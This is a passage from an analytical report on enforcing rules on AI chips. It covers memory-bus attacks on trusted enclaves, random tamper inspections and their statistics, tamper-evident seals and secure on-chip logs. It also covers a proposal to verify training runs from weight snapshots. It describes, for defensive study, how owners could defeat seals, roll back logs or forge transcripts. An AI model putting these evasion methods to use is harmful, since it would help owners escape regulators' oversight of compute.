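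The damage from a stolen secret depends on how many devices share it. If each chip has its own key, a verifier with a good list of chips might notice a hundred machines using the same identity and could reject it. The verifier can't make this check if the chips share a secret. Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of $57 million, kept one master key in the enclaves of all its validators, the computers that run the network. Chuang and colleagues used their memory device to extract a key from one of these enclaves, and used that key to obtain the master key. This broke confidentiality for the whole network, and they did not need to forge an attestation.

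### Why vendors exclude physical attack

The vendors did not dispute these findings. In response to Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel said that its encryption does not protect against a device on the memory connection, and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a recognised vulnerability. It recommended a stronger memory mode, available on some newer processors, against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel announced no change of position after the later TEE.fail attack (*TEE.fail*, 2025).

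AMD also said in two bulletins, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it plans no mitigations because the threat model for SEV-SNP excludes physical attacks. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) points out that threat models for this kind of product have always excluded such attacks.

Intel's early SGX, on personal computers, protected memory against alteration and against the return of old data, but could cover only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up those protections on servers to cover a terabyte. The resulting weakness is in the circuitry, and Intel has indicated that no update can fix it on existing processors. However, the code that enforces a link limit or counts down a licence needs very little memory, so a designer could give it the older, stronger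 protection or keep all of it inside the chip.

The other reason is that cloud customers have little to fear from physical attack. They worry mainly about outsiders, other customers on the same server and administrators who abuse their software access, all of whom the cloud company keeps away from the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, lists the hosting company among the parties a customer has to trust not to attack the silicon. It treats the memory attacks of 2025 as confirmation that physical attacks belong outside the threat model.

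That trust is reasonable in a large commercial data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's sites. An outsider would have to get equipment past these controls, install it on a running server and extract the data, probably with help from several people who might reveal the plan. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that the cloud company itself has a reputation to lose, so it has little reason to attack its own customers.

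Site security does not help a regulator who suspects the owner, because the guards work for the owner and would keep out inspectors as readily as thieves. The owner can have a technician fit a device to a server, after practising on spare machines and choosing a quiet week. Concern for reputation still deters the owner somewhat, but only if the owner expects the attack to be discovered, which is unlikely under silent enforcement.

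Blockchain companies have already tried using enclaves on machines whose owners they do not trust. Many of their networks let anyone join with a computer that passes attestation, wherever it is. They relied on the hardware to restrain its owner, as a silent rule in an AI chip must. Chuang and colleagues showed that the operator of a machine in BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars in Ethereum transactions each month, could extract the machine's secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. The WireTap paper advises such networks to stop accepting arbitrary participants as trusted.

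Most of the remedies proposed since then rely on knowing where a machine is and who holds it. *Proof of Cloud* combines the enclave's attestation with a statement, signed by the cloud company, that the machine is in its data centre. Intel has designed a Platform Ownership Endorsement that would let an operator sign for the processors it controls, although the tools had not been released when the Ritual engineer described it. These schemes could help a regulator find smuggled AI chips, because no reputable operator would vouch for them, but they can't help if the operator who signs is the company under investigation.

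Vendors also exclude some attacks that need no physical access. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that most deployments exclude side channels, which leak clues about a program's work through its timing and its use of shared parts of the processor. In its bulletin on *TDXRay*, AMD called the techniques already known and out of scope. AMD did accept Fabricked as a vulnerability, because its threat model already treats motherboard firmware as hostile. The threat model is therefore the most useful document a vendor can give a regulator, since it shows in advance which failures the vendor will repair.

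The software attacks may be the greater danger to a rule that covers many chips, because an owner could load malicious firmware onto a thousand servers without opening any of them, and then decline AMD's updates.

### Evidence that hardware can hold

None of the attacks in the table required altering the silicon, which is harder than tampering with a circuit board. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor write in *SoK* that the parts an attacker has to manipulate on a board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those inside a chip, and the tools are correspondingly cheaper. A chip may also contain more than a billion transistors, and the attacker has to work out which to change.

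A review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards concluded that proper design and careful implementation could have prevented most of them. If a chip encrypts and authenticates everything that leaves it, an attacker gains nothing by putting a device on the board and has to attack the silicon itself. The memory attacks succeeded where the designers had left out part of that protection.

Microsoft followed this approach with its Xbox One games console. Its designers treated "every exposed pin" on the circuit board as a possible point of attack, but did not worry about attacks on the silicon, because those would cost more than several video games. That reasoning does not apply to AI chips, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. Harrison and colleagues consider attacks on the silicon a realistic threat when the opponent is a state.

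Banks have long used devices that must resist people with physical access. A hardware security module is a sealed unit that holds cryptographic keys and performs calculations with them, and many buyers require a certificate under the American standard FIPS 140. The current version has four levels:

- **Level 1** requires no special physical protection beyond production-grade components.
- **Level 2** requires tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings that show damage.
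- **Level 3** requires a stronger enclosure and circuits that erase the keys when someone opens it.
- **Level 4** requires the module to detect penetration from any direction, and to protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

IBM's 4758 reached the top level of an earlier version of the standard in 1998, and nobody is known to have broken through its casing. That record is probably the best evidence that a small device can withstand an owner with time and tools. But in 2001 two Cambridge researchers extracted keys from a 4758 through a flaw in IBM's banking software. Certifying the enclosure therefore doesn't guarantee that the rule's code is free of errors.

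A regulator also needs to know what the certificate covers. If a certified module stops an AI chip by sending a plain signal along an exposed wire, an attacker can interfere with the wire instead of attacking the module. Sealing the AI chip inside the module would avoid this, but an H100 can draw 700 watts, and the enclosure would have to let that heat out. Building the security circuits into the AI chip itself avoids both problems, but the certification then has to cover a much more complicated product.

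Cost also deters physical attacks if an attacker has to pay it again for every chip. Ansari sorts opponents into three tiers. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups outside government could add fault injection and side-channel attacks on selected chips. States could edit or probe the silicon, but Ansari judges that doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible even for them. He considers a back door planted during design or manufacture the more serious threat. On this view, protection is good enough against the first two tiers when breaking the rule costs more than obeying it.

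Whether physical attacks scale therefore depends on whether the attacker has to get inside the chip. Suppose an owner has 10,000 AI chips in 1,250 servers, eight to a server. At 15 minutes per server, the time reported for TEE.fail, two technicians could attack them all in about four working weeks, not counting the time to open and move the machines. A $200 device for every server would cost $250,000, less than 0.1% of the $300 million the owner would have paid for the chips at $30,000 each. But if the rule were enforced inside the silicon and each chip took the three days assumed earlier, ten teams would need 3,000 days, or more than eight years.

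The cheaper figures come from attacks on server processors, and nobody has published an equivalent attack on a link limit in an AI chip. They still give a regulator reason to distrust a vendor's estimate of what an attack would cost. Earlier research had put the equipment for this kind of memory attack at about $170,000, and some blockchain projects had told their users that such attacks were too expensive to worry about. Chuang and colleagues then carried out such an attack for less than $1,000. Within a year, the DDRop researchers had built a faster, smaller device for less than $200 and published its design, so the next attacker would not have to pay for the research.

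## Inspecting a random sample of chips for tampering

Random inspection is the simplest audit feature to add to silent enforcement, because the chip does not have to send anything. The regulator can also use the results to estimate the evasion rate for the whole fleet. CNAS expected on-chip rules to need this kind of support, and called for a way to track who owns data-centre AI chips and for inspections for tampering where necessary.

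### Listing the chips and drawing the sample

The regulator first needs a sampling frame, the list of chips from which inspectors draw their sample. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a directory that tracks chips from the factory. Fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable chips in 2023, so monitors could count the chips as they left the production lines. Whoever held the chips during packaging and transport would be responsible for any that went missing. When a chip reached its buyer, the directory would record its serial number under the buyer's name, and the buyer would report if it was resold or damaged. The directory would start out incomplete, because companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and governments may be unable to find many of them.

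The regulator then draws serial numbers at random, because an owner who could predict the choice could leave those chips intact and tamper with others. The draw should cover the whole fleet. Suppose 100,000 chips are spread equally over 100 data centres, one of which has tampered with all 1,000 of its chips. If inspectors draw 300 serial numbers from the full list, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one tampered chip, but they would have to visit about 95 data centres. If they reduce travel by choosing ten data centres and examining 30 chips in each, they have only a 10% chance of visiting the one with tampered chips.

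Shavit suggests taking the selected chips to a neutral inspection site instead. Servers are easy to remove, and the owner can take out the storage drives first, so the inspectors see neither the building nor the data. This would suit owners who don't want foreign inspectors in their data centres, but it also gives a dishonest owner time alone with the chips unless the inspectors collect them.

### Giving short notice

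Owners need some warning so that they can let inspectors through security and take servers out of use. But a long warning would give a cheating owner time to remove an attack device from a server or borrow intact chips from another site. Shavit also expects some owners to put off installing the required firmware until shortly before an inspection. A regulator could name the building a few hours ahead, forbid owners to move any chips out of it in the meantime, and reveal the serial numbers of the chips to be inspected only when the inspectors arrive.

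The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long carried out inspections at short notice. Its standard safeguards agreement provides for a week's notice of most routine inspections, and 24 hours at sites with larger amounts of plutonium or more highly enriched uranium. It also lets the agency make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

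At some plants that make reactor fuel, the operator regularly files a declaration of its stock before it knows whether an inspection will follow. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on randomly chosen days and compare the stock with the declaration. Chip owners could do the same by filing the location of every chip, listed by serial number, each day. An owner who had moved chips to a secret site would have to declare them missing or file a false location that an inspector might check the same day.

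### What tamper evidence consists of

At the site, inspectors first compare the chip's serial number with the one they drew for the sample. Manufacturers often burn the number into the chip, where inspectors can read it by eye and electronically. A match shows that the owner has presented the right chip and has not secretly resold it. The inspectors also read the chip's log, if it keeps one, and then look for signs of tampering.

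The simplest sign of tampering is a broken seal. Manufacturers can also set a device in hard, opaque resin, so that cutting or drilling leaves marks.

A conductive mesh is a sheet of fine electrical tracks wrapped around the device. If someone cuts a track, a circuit detects the break and erases the device's keys, so an inspector who finds the keys gone knows that something has happened. The IBM 4758 had four overlapping zigzag tracks in a flexible sheet. *Tamper Resistance* reports that IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material, so an attacker cutting into it would have trouble finding the tracks. Simpler designs have done less well. In 2018 a researcher reached a working chip protected by wires set in resin.

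Some enclosures have a physical fingerprint. Tiny manufacturing differences give each cover different electrical properties, which the device can measure and use to calculate a key. Drilling through the cover or lifting it changes these properties, so the device can't reproduce the key, even if somebody carefully puts the cover back. Unlike a mesh, a fingerprint doesn't need a battery to detect tampering that happens while the power is off, because the device measures the cover again the next time it starts.

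A seal on a server's case would be of limited use in a large data centre, where technicians open servers all the time to replace failed parts. Signs of tampering on the AI chip's own package would be more informative, because an owner rarely has a legitimate reason to open it. Enclosures can also protect a verifier's own equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes devices that would record data passing between AI servers. It suggests putting them in tamper-evident, and ideally also tamper-proof, enclosures and routinely inspecting a random sample.

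Shavit argues that inspection can catch even well-resourced owners, because most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways nearly impossible to hide. This is plausible for attacks that cut into the silicon. But the memory attacks of 2025 and 2026 did not alter the silicon, and a firmware attack need not leave any physical mark.

### How often inspectors miss tampering

Seals have done poorly in published tests. In *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) reported on 244 designs that they had studied in detail at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They were able to remove every one, including seals used in nuclear applications, and reseal the container without detection. One practised person with simple tools needed a median of 43 seconds. Each extra dollar a seal cost added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time needed.

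These tests measured what a skilled attacker could do, so they don't show how often nuclear inspectors miss tampering in practice. They are also twenty years old. But they show that an intact-looking seal is weak evidence against tampering if the owner has had months to practise on identical seals.

Better inspection can make up for some of this weakness. Johnston and colleagues found simple, inexpensive countermeasures to 60% of their attacks, more often by changing how people installed and checked the seal than by changing the seal itself. Inspectors need to know the likely attacks, study examples of attacked seals and practise a great deal. Many organisations were unwilling to pay for this. Andrew Appel also concluded, in a 2011 case study of voting machines that Schneier highlighted in *Security Seals*, that the effectiveness of seals depends on the procedure for applying and inspecting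 them.

Johnston's team thought that ordinary seals had a basic design flaw because they must preserve evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the evidence or fit a counterfeit. The team proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold secret information and erase it when someone opens the container. One prototype, with $8 of parts, calculated a new code every minute from a secret key. When the container was opened, the seal destroyed the key and displayed the time and the code for that minute. An intruder who had opened the container earlier could not work out what code the seal should show when the inspector came. The inspector did not know the code in advance either, so headquarters could use it to check that the inspector had really made the visit. Meshes and fingerprinted covers apply the same principle to electronic devices.

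Electronic seals can also raise false alarms. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that a flat battery looks the same as tampering. If 0.5% of intact chips appeared to have been opened, a sample of 300 would produce one or two false alarms on average, so the regulator would need a second examination before accusing anyone.

A regulator can measure how often its inspectors miss tampering by tampering with some chips itself and mixing them in with intact ones. If the inspectors find 15 of 30 tampered chips, their sensitivity is about 50%. That figure covers only the attacks the regulator knows how to carry out, so sensitivity to an unfamiliar attack may be much lower.

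### Testing the rule and taking chips apart

Since some attacks leave no mark, inspectors should also test whether the chip still enforces the rule. They could repeat the laboratory's tests on site, but should use their own equipment because a compromised server could give false results. A chip that passes may still have a bypass that the owner switched off after hearing about the inspection, which is another reason to give short notice.

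The regulator can also use these tests to estimate how many chips have received a repair. If 60 of 300 sampled chips lack the latest security patch, an estimated 20% of the fleet lacks it, with a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points.

A few chips then go to a laboratory, where technicians remove the packaging, photograph the circuits under a microscope and compare them with a reference design. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to Ansari, so the technicians would probably concentrate on the circuits that enforce the rule. The analysis destroys the chip, so the regulator would presumably have to compensate the owner. At $30,000 each, ten chips would cost $300,000, not including the laboratory work.

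If 1% of chips have been tampered with, a random sample of ten has only about a 10% chance of including one of them. The regulator would do better to dismantle mostly chips that looked suspicious, plus a few that passed inspection to learn what the inspectors overlook. But a back door added at the factory may be in every chip of the design, in which case the technicians need only one chip to find it, provided they recognise it.

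### How many chips to inspect

Let f be the evasion rate and s the sensitivity, the probability that an inspector recognises a tampered chip. A randomly drawn chip leads to a finding with probability f × s, because the chip has to be a tampered one and the inspector has to notice. It leads to no finding with probability 1 − fs. If the fleet is much larger than the sample, n chips all lead to no finding with probability (1 − fs)^n. The chance of at least one finding is therefore:

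P(detection) = 1 − (1 − fs)^n

The table gives some results.

| Evasion rate | Sensitivity | Chips inspected | Chance of at least one finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 300 | 78% |
| 1% | 50% | 598 | 95% |

If inspectors miss half of the tampered chips, inspecting twice as many makes up for it only if the misses are independent. An owner will probably use the same method on every chip they tamper with, and inspectors may be unable to recognise that method at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method leaves a trace inspectors always find, and a 50% chance that it leaves none. At an evasion rate of 1%, a sample of 300 chips then has a 48% chance of detecting the tampering, compared with 78% if the misses were independent, and no sample can do better than 50%. Adding a second type of examination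 may therefore be a better use of money than inspecting more chips.

To detect an evasion rate of 1%, inspectors need to sample 299 chips whether the country has 100,000 or ten million, because the formula does not include the size of the fleet. But a regulator may care about a fixed number of chips instead of a percentage, because an illegal training run needs a certain number of chips however many others exist. Shavit calculated how many inspections per year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days. For H100s that occasionally logged their work, the answer was 7 for an owner of 1,000 chips, 771 for an owner of 100,000 and about 77,000 for an owner of ten million.

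Shavit also estimated the staff needed to police runs of that size worldwide. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. At the same pace, one inspector could examine the 299 chips in about four months, though travel to 95 buildings would add to that.

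According to *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, nuclear inspectors' sampling plans aim to detect, with a required probability, the diversion of one "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material needed for a bomb. A chip regulator would have to set an equivalent number of tampered chips for each rule. Ten tampered chips hardly matter under offline licensing, but under a link limit they might be enough for the relay attack that O'Gara and colleagues describe. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten tampered chips among 100,000, inspectors would have to examine about 26,000. Random inspection is therefore much better suited to enforcing licences than to finding a few relay chips.

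Inspectors will often find no tampering. The rule of three then gives a quick upper limit on the evasion rate f of about 3/n at 95% confidence, where n is the number of chips inspected. At this limit, a sample would be clean only 5% of the time, so (1 − f)^n = 0.05. This gives f ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean inspections, the evasion rate is probably below 1%, which still allows for up to 1,000 tampered chips in a fleet of 100,000. If inspectors detect only half of the tampered chips they examine, the limit doubles to 2%.

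### Chips that are missing from the list

All these figures assume that the sample is drawn from a complete list of chips. A cheating owner has good reason to keep tampered chips off that list, so a high share of them will probably be missing.

Suppose that owners have tampered with 1,000 of 100,000 chips, and that 800 of the 1,000 are missing from the list inspectors sample from. The list then contains 99,200 chips, of which 200, or about 0.2%, are tampered with. Even if inspectors never miss a tampered chip, a sample of 300 detects tampering with a probability of 1 − (1 − 200/99,200)^300, or about 45%. With a complete list, the probability would be 95%. The regulator could get back to 95% by inspecting 1,485 chips, but would have no way of knowing that this was necessary. If all 1,000 were missing from the list, inspectors would find none of them even if they examined every chip on it.

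If owners compile the list of chips, they can leave out the 800. If the list comes from the factory's records, the 800 stay on it until somebody accounts for them. A sample of 300 from all 100,000 chips then has a 91% chance of including at least one of the missing chips, which the owner will be unable to produce. If inspectors count both absent and tampered chips as findings, the chance of at least one finding returns to 95%.

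Inspectors lose this advantage if they take the next chip on the list whenever an owner says that one is unavailable. They are then in effect sampling from the 99,200 chips the owner is willing to show, and the probability falls back to 45%.

Chips also disappear for innocent reasons. If owners had thrown away 2,000 burnt-out chips without keeping proof, a sample of 300 would include about six of these and only two or three of the hidden ones. The regulator could require owners to keep dead chips or return them to the manufacturer, so that few chips would be missing without explanation. Shavit proposes investigating any owner who reports that a large number of chips were lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

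The IAEA treats gaps in records similarly. Its Safeguards Glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency within an operator's records, or between those records and what inspectors observe. If nobody can explain it satisfactorily, the agency may conclude that nuclear material is missing. The glossary also lists possible anomalies, which are signs that a state may have diverted material or is preventing the agency from reaching a conclusion. These include denying inspectors access, failing to follow the agreed sampling methods and tampering with the agency's equipment. Shavit likewise treats refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as it would be in a financial audit. Without such a rule, an owner with something to hide could refuse the inspection and pay a small fine.

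Chips that never entered the records are harder to deal with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors count the declared chips in each data centre and install security cameras to make sure the chips stay there. The cameras can't reveal chips that never reached a declared site because smugglers diverted them, so a regulator has to estimate the number of diverted chips from other evidence, such as smuggling cases.

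### When inspection deters cheating

A regulator would rather deter tampering than discover it, and deterrence may need much less than a 95% chance of detection. Suppose an owner would gain an amount G by breaking the rule undetected, but would lose the gain and pay a penalty L if caught. If the probability of detection is P, cheating gives the owner an expected return of (1 − P)G − PL. This is negative when:

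P > G / (G + L)

If the gain is $50 million and the penalty is $200 million, a detection probability above 20% is enough to deter the owner. With perfect inspectors and an evasion rate of 1%, this requires inspecting 23 chips. If the penalty is only $10 million, the probability has to exceed 83%, which requires inspecting 179 chips. The 45% chance of detection with the incomplete list in the example above would deter an owner facing the $200 million penalty but not one facing the $10 million penalty.

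This calculation applies to what Shavit calls a covert adversary, a party that will break the rule only if it can still appear to comply. It does not apply to a state that is prepared to be caught, or a company that expects to go bankrupt before anyone can collect the fine. Owners also act on how likely they think they are to be caught, so a regulator whose inspectors have never caught anyone may struggle to convince them that the risk is real.

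The regulator has incentives too, which game theorists study in a model called the inspection game. If every owner complied, the regulator could save money by not inspecting. Owners would then start to cheat and inspections would become worthwhile again, so neither side can settle on always doing the same thing. In the stable outcome, the regulator inspects just often enough that owners gain nothing on average by cheating, and owners cheat just often enough to make inspections worth their cost.

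Suppose an inspection costs $1 million and has a 95% chance of exposing an owner who is cheating, and the regulator values each exposure at $100 million. Inspections are then worth their cost if at least 1/(0.95 × 100), or about 1%, of owners are cheating, so the model predicts that about 1% will cheat. In the model, a larger fine doesn't change this share, because the regulator can deter owners with fewer inspections and cuts back on them.

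A regulator can avoid this result by committing to a rate of inspection in advance. With a gain of $50 million and a penalty of $200 million, each owner needs to face a 20% chance of detection per year. If an inspection detects cheating 95% of the time, each owner's chance of being inspected has to be slightly more than 21% per year. Owners who believe that the regulator will keep to this rate do better by complying. The regulator has to keep to it even after years in which inspectors find nothing and a finance ministry questions the expense, so a legal minimum number of inspections would be more credible than an annual decision.

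## Keeping a tamper-evident log on the chip

If an owner switched off the link limit in March, trained a model across fifty pods and restored the limit in May, the chip may pass every test an inspector runs in June. An on-device log could give the inspector a record of those earlier months.

Most of the log would probably sit on the owner's drives, because a chip has little permanent memory. The standard method for keeping a log on a machine controlled by someone untrusted comes from Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). They point out that cryptography can only ensure that a verifier notices deleted entries, not prevent anyone from deleting them.

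### What the entries would prove

| Entry | What a genuine entry proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware change | Which version the chip installed | Whether that version has a flaw |
| Licence use | Which licence the chip accepted and how much of it the owner used | Whether somebody stole the key that signed the licence |
| Blocked operation | The rule was active at that moment | Whether the cause was an evasion attempt or a botched repair |
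| Power gap | The chip was off for a time | What anyone did to it meanwhile |
| Operation count | How much arithmetic the chip did | What the arithmetic was for, and which other chips took part |
| Hash of a model's weights | The chip held exactly those numbers | How the owner produced them |

Records of blocked operations would give a regulator evidence that the rule is working even on chips whose owners have no complaints. If 300 sampled chips recorded 40 blocked connections one year and none in the year after a firmware update, the update may have broken the link limit.

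Operation counts are the log entries most relevant to a legal limit on training, but Ansari puts on-chip counters in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He suggests adapting the counters on existing chips for domestic regulation, where operators cooperate, and developing counters in a sealed enclosure for cases that need more assurance.

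An auditor also can't tell from a count of operations whether the chips did one large training run or several small ones. At an H100's peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, 4,000 chips working for 30 days perform about 10^25 operations, whether they train one model or forty. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware could also verify how many chips are connected at high speed, which would help link the counts to a particular run.

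### Building the log

The first component is a hash function, which turns any file into a short number of fixed length. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The chip hashes the first entry, then hashes each later entry together with the hash before it:

H1 = hash(entry 1)
H2 = hash(entry 2, H1)
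H3 = hash(entry 3, H2)
H4 = hash(entry 4, H3)

The result is a hash chain, in which each hash depends on every entry so far. The table shows a log of four entries, with invented four-character codes in place of full hashes. In the last column, the owner has changed entry 2 to read "routine restart".

| Entry | Event | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firmware version 12 installed | 4f1a | 4f1a |
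| 2 | Connection outside the pod blocked | 9c07 | e352 |
| 3 | Licence 58 loaded | 21bd | 70c8 |
| 4 | Power off for 31 hours | d86e | 1b94 |

A verifier who already knows that the fourth hash should be d86e will notice the change. But anyone can calculate hashes, so the owner can replace the old ones with those in the last column, and a verifier who has never seen the log will find a consistent chain.

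The second component is therefore a secret key. When the log begins, the chip and the verifier share a key, K1. The chip uses K1 to calculate a tag for the first hash, which nobody can do without the key. It then calculates a new key, K2 = hash(K1), and erases K1. It uses K2 to tag the second hash, replaces K2 with K3, and so on. Hash functions work in only one direction, so someone who finds K5 in the chip can calculate K6 but not K4. This property is called forward security.

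If the owner breaks into the chip just after entry 4, the only key there is K5. To tag the altered chain, the owner would need K2, K3 and K4, which are no longer on the chip. The verifier kept K1, so it can calculate all the keys and detect that the tags for entries 2, 3 and 4 do not match the altered hashes.

The verifier has to check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey treated a valid tag on the latest hash as proof of every earlier entry, but Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), found a way to exploit this. After altering entry 2, the owner can add a fifth entry to the false chain and tag it correctly with K5. A verifier who checked only the last tag would accept the whole log.

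A shared key also lets the verifier forge entries, which would matter if a state accused a rival of breaking a treaty. Ma and Tsudik describe a version that uses digital signatures instead, so that anyone can check the log but only the chip can write to it. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme replaces the key after every entry. A designer could instead replace it once a day at midnight, but an owner who broke into the chip at noon could then rewrite that day's earlier entries.

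### Cutting off the end or restoring an old copy

Suppose the owner leaves entry 2 alone and deletes entry 4, to hide the 31 hours when technicians were working on the chip. The remaining three entries have correct hashes and tags, and nothing in them indicates that a fourth existed. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and found that Schneier and Kelsey's method does not prevent it while the log is still open. A closed log ends with a special final record, so a verifier would notice if that record was missing.

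The owner can't write a harmless replacement for entry 4, because K4 is gone. If the chip then writes entry 5, the gap becomes visible. If the chip made at least one entry a day, a truncated log would be noticeable because its entries would stop too early. Ma and Tsudik object that a fixed schedule wastes a machine's resources, but one extra entry a day would use almost none of an AI chip's resources.

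Their remedy is to combine all the tags into one and erase the individual tags, so that an intruder can't remove the contribution of entry 4. This works against an intruder who arrives after entry 4 is logged, but a chip's owner can copy the drive every day. If the combined tag is stored on that drive, the owner can restore the copy made just after entry 3, which includes the tag that was valid then.

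Restoring an old copy of the log, or rollback, is more dangerous if it also restores the key. The chip would then resume from K4 as though the fourth event had never happened and build a false history with valid tags. To prevent this, the chip needs a monotonic counter, a number that its circuitry can raise but never lower. Tiny fuses that the chip burns out one at a time can serve as this counter. The chip raises the counter for each entry and includes the new value in the entry. After the rollback, the log has three entries but the counter stands at 4, so the next entry will be numbered 5.

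The counter must be in a part of the chip that the owner has not compromised. If the owner controls the firmware that reports the counter's value, they can make it report a false value.

A verifier can also guard against rollback by keeping an old hash. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach have the verifier collect the log's latest hash from time to time and later demand proof that the current log continues the earlier one. An owner who had handed over the hash d86e could not later pass off a log without entry 4. A chip with an offline licence could include its log's latest hash, typically 32 bytes long, in each renewal request.

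Chips could also store each other's hashes. Schneier and Kelsey proposed this for electronic wallets that exchange money and seldom contact a bank, and it would suit a pod of AI chips that communicate constantly. If 64 chips exchanged hashes every day, an owner who wanted to rewrite one chip's history would have to explain why it didn't match the logs of the other 63.

Crosby and Wallach also made large logs quicker to check. They hash events in pairs, then hash those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains at the top. To prove that one event is in the log, the owner supplies only the hashes along its path to the top. In a log of 80 million events, which 100,000 chips could produce with 800 entries each, the proof took about 3 kilobytes. The same proof with a hash chain might take 800 megabytes. They also warn that a log is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows nobody will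 audit it, so random inspections are still needed.

### What the log misses

Forward security protects the log entries a chip made before an attacker took control of it. After that, the attacker can make the chip write any entry, with valid hashes, valid tags and a rising counter.

If a sensor detects an intrusion and the chip starts to record it, an attacker who gains control before the chip replaces the key can rewrite even that last honest entry. Schneier and Kelsey add that a careful attacker could break in without setting off any alarm and record a fake attack hours later, so that investigators would trust the entries made in between. A clean log therefore can't prove that a chip was intact at a given time.

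Some attacks leave no entry because they bypass the rule at a lower level than the log. If an owner routes data around the circuit that enforces the link limit, the firmware has no blocked connection to record. The memory attacks of 2025 and 2026 would probably have left no entry either.

A log can still make inspections more productive by recording failed attempts, old firmware and unexplained power gaps. Suppose inspectors recognise half of all tampered chips by examining them, and the log exposes 40% of the ones they would have missed. Together, these methods detect 70% of tampered chips. At an evasion rate of 1%, inspectors then need to inspect 427 chips instead of 598 for a 95% chance of detecting at least one tampered chip.

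### Shavit's proposal for checking training runs

Shavit's 2023 proposal is the most detailed one for a log on AI chips. It is meant to let a verifier who never sees the model detect training runs that break a rule, for example by using too much computation or forbidden data.

The log records a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model is too big for one chip's memory, so each chip holds a portion of the weights, called a shard, and updates it at every training step. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, and their values depend almost entirely on the run's data, settings and random starting point, so they serve as a fingerprint of that run.

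At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies its shard of the weights to the owner's storage. It also hashes the shard and keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. The timing must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each snapshot.

The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the code and settings, the data in the order used, and copies of the whole model at intervals. The developer gives the verifier only hashes of these. Inspectors then pick chips at random and read the snapshot hashes in their logs, and the developer must match each one to a transcript. Small runs need transcripts too, because a single shard doesn't reveal how large the run was.

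The two sides check the transcript on a neutral cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the real data, and the cluster checks it against the hashes. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the cluster repeats only a few short segments chosen by the verifier. Small hardware errors make two runs diverge, so the new weights only need to be close to the saved ones. The cluster then tests whether the run obeyed the rule and reports pass or fail.

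A developer might still defeat this check by inventing a false transcript that ends in the right weights. For example, it could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights generated by a known program. The rules could also require the developer to log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when nobody can know which weights the chip will record. But logging in advance doesn't work for methods such as online reinforcement learning, which generate new data during training.

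No reliable test for false transcripts existed when Shavit wrote. Researchers had proposed a similar check, called proof of learning, to help developers prove they had trained a model, and others had found ways to fool it. Shavit's version of the problem is harder because the cheating developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on training. He thought imperfect tests might still deter cheating, because developers must submit transcripts without knowing which tests the verifier will use.

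The firmware also has to determine which part of memory holds the weights, and whether the chip is training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Shavit had no simple way to tell these workloads apart, and accepted that owners would have to exempt some chips. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner allowed the verifier to monitor, so the owner could do a forbidden training run on the exempt ones.

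### The sampling figures and later work

The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to sample each year from an owner of 100,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end.

| Size of run (operations) | H100s needed for 30 days | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3, 2020) | about 120 | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (PaLM, 2022) | about 990 | 2,980 |
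| 9.9 × 10^24 | about 3,800 | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | about 49,000 | 60 |

For the third row, about 3.8% of the owner's chips take part. Each makes a snapshot every ten days on average, so it has a 95% chance of making at least one in 30 days. A randomly drawn chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and inspectors need to draw about 63 chips a month.

Shavit assumed that the chips run at full theoretical speed. Real training is slower and needs more chips or more time, which makes it easier to detect. He also calculated that an owner who uses fewer chips and takes 100 times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors have more opportunities to sample the chips. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

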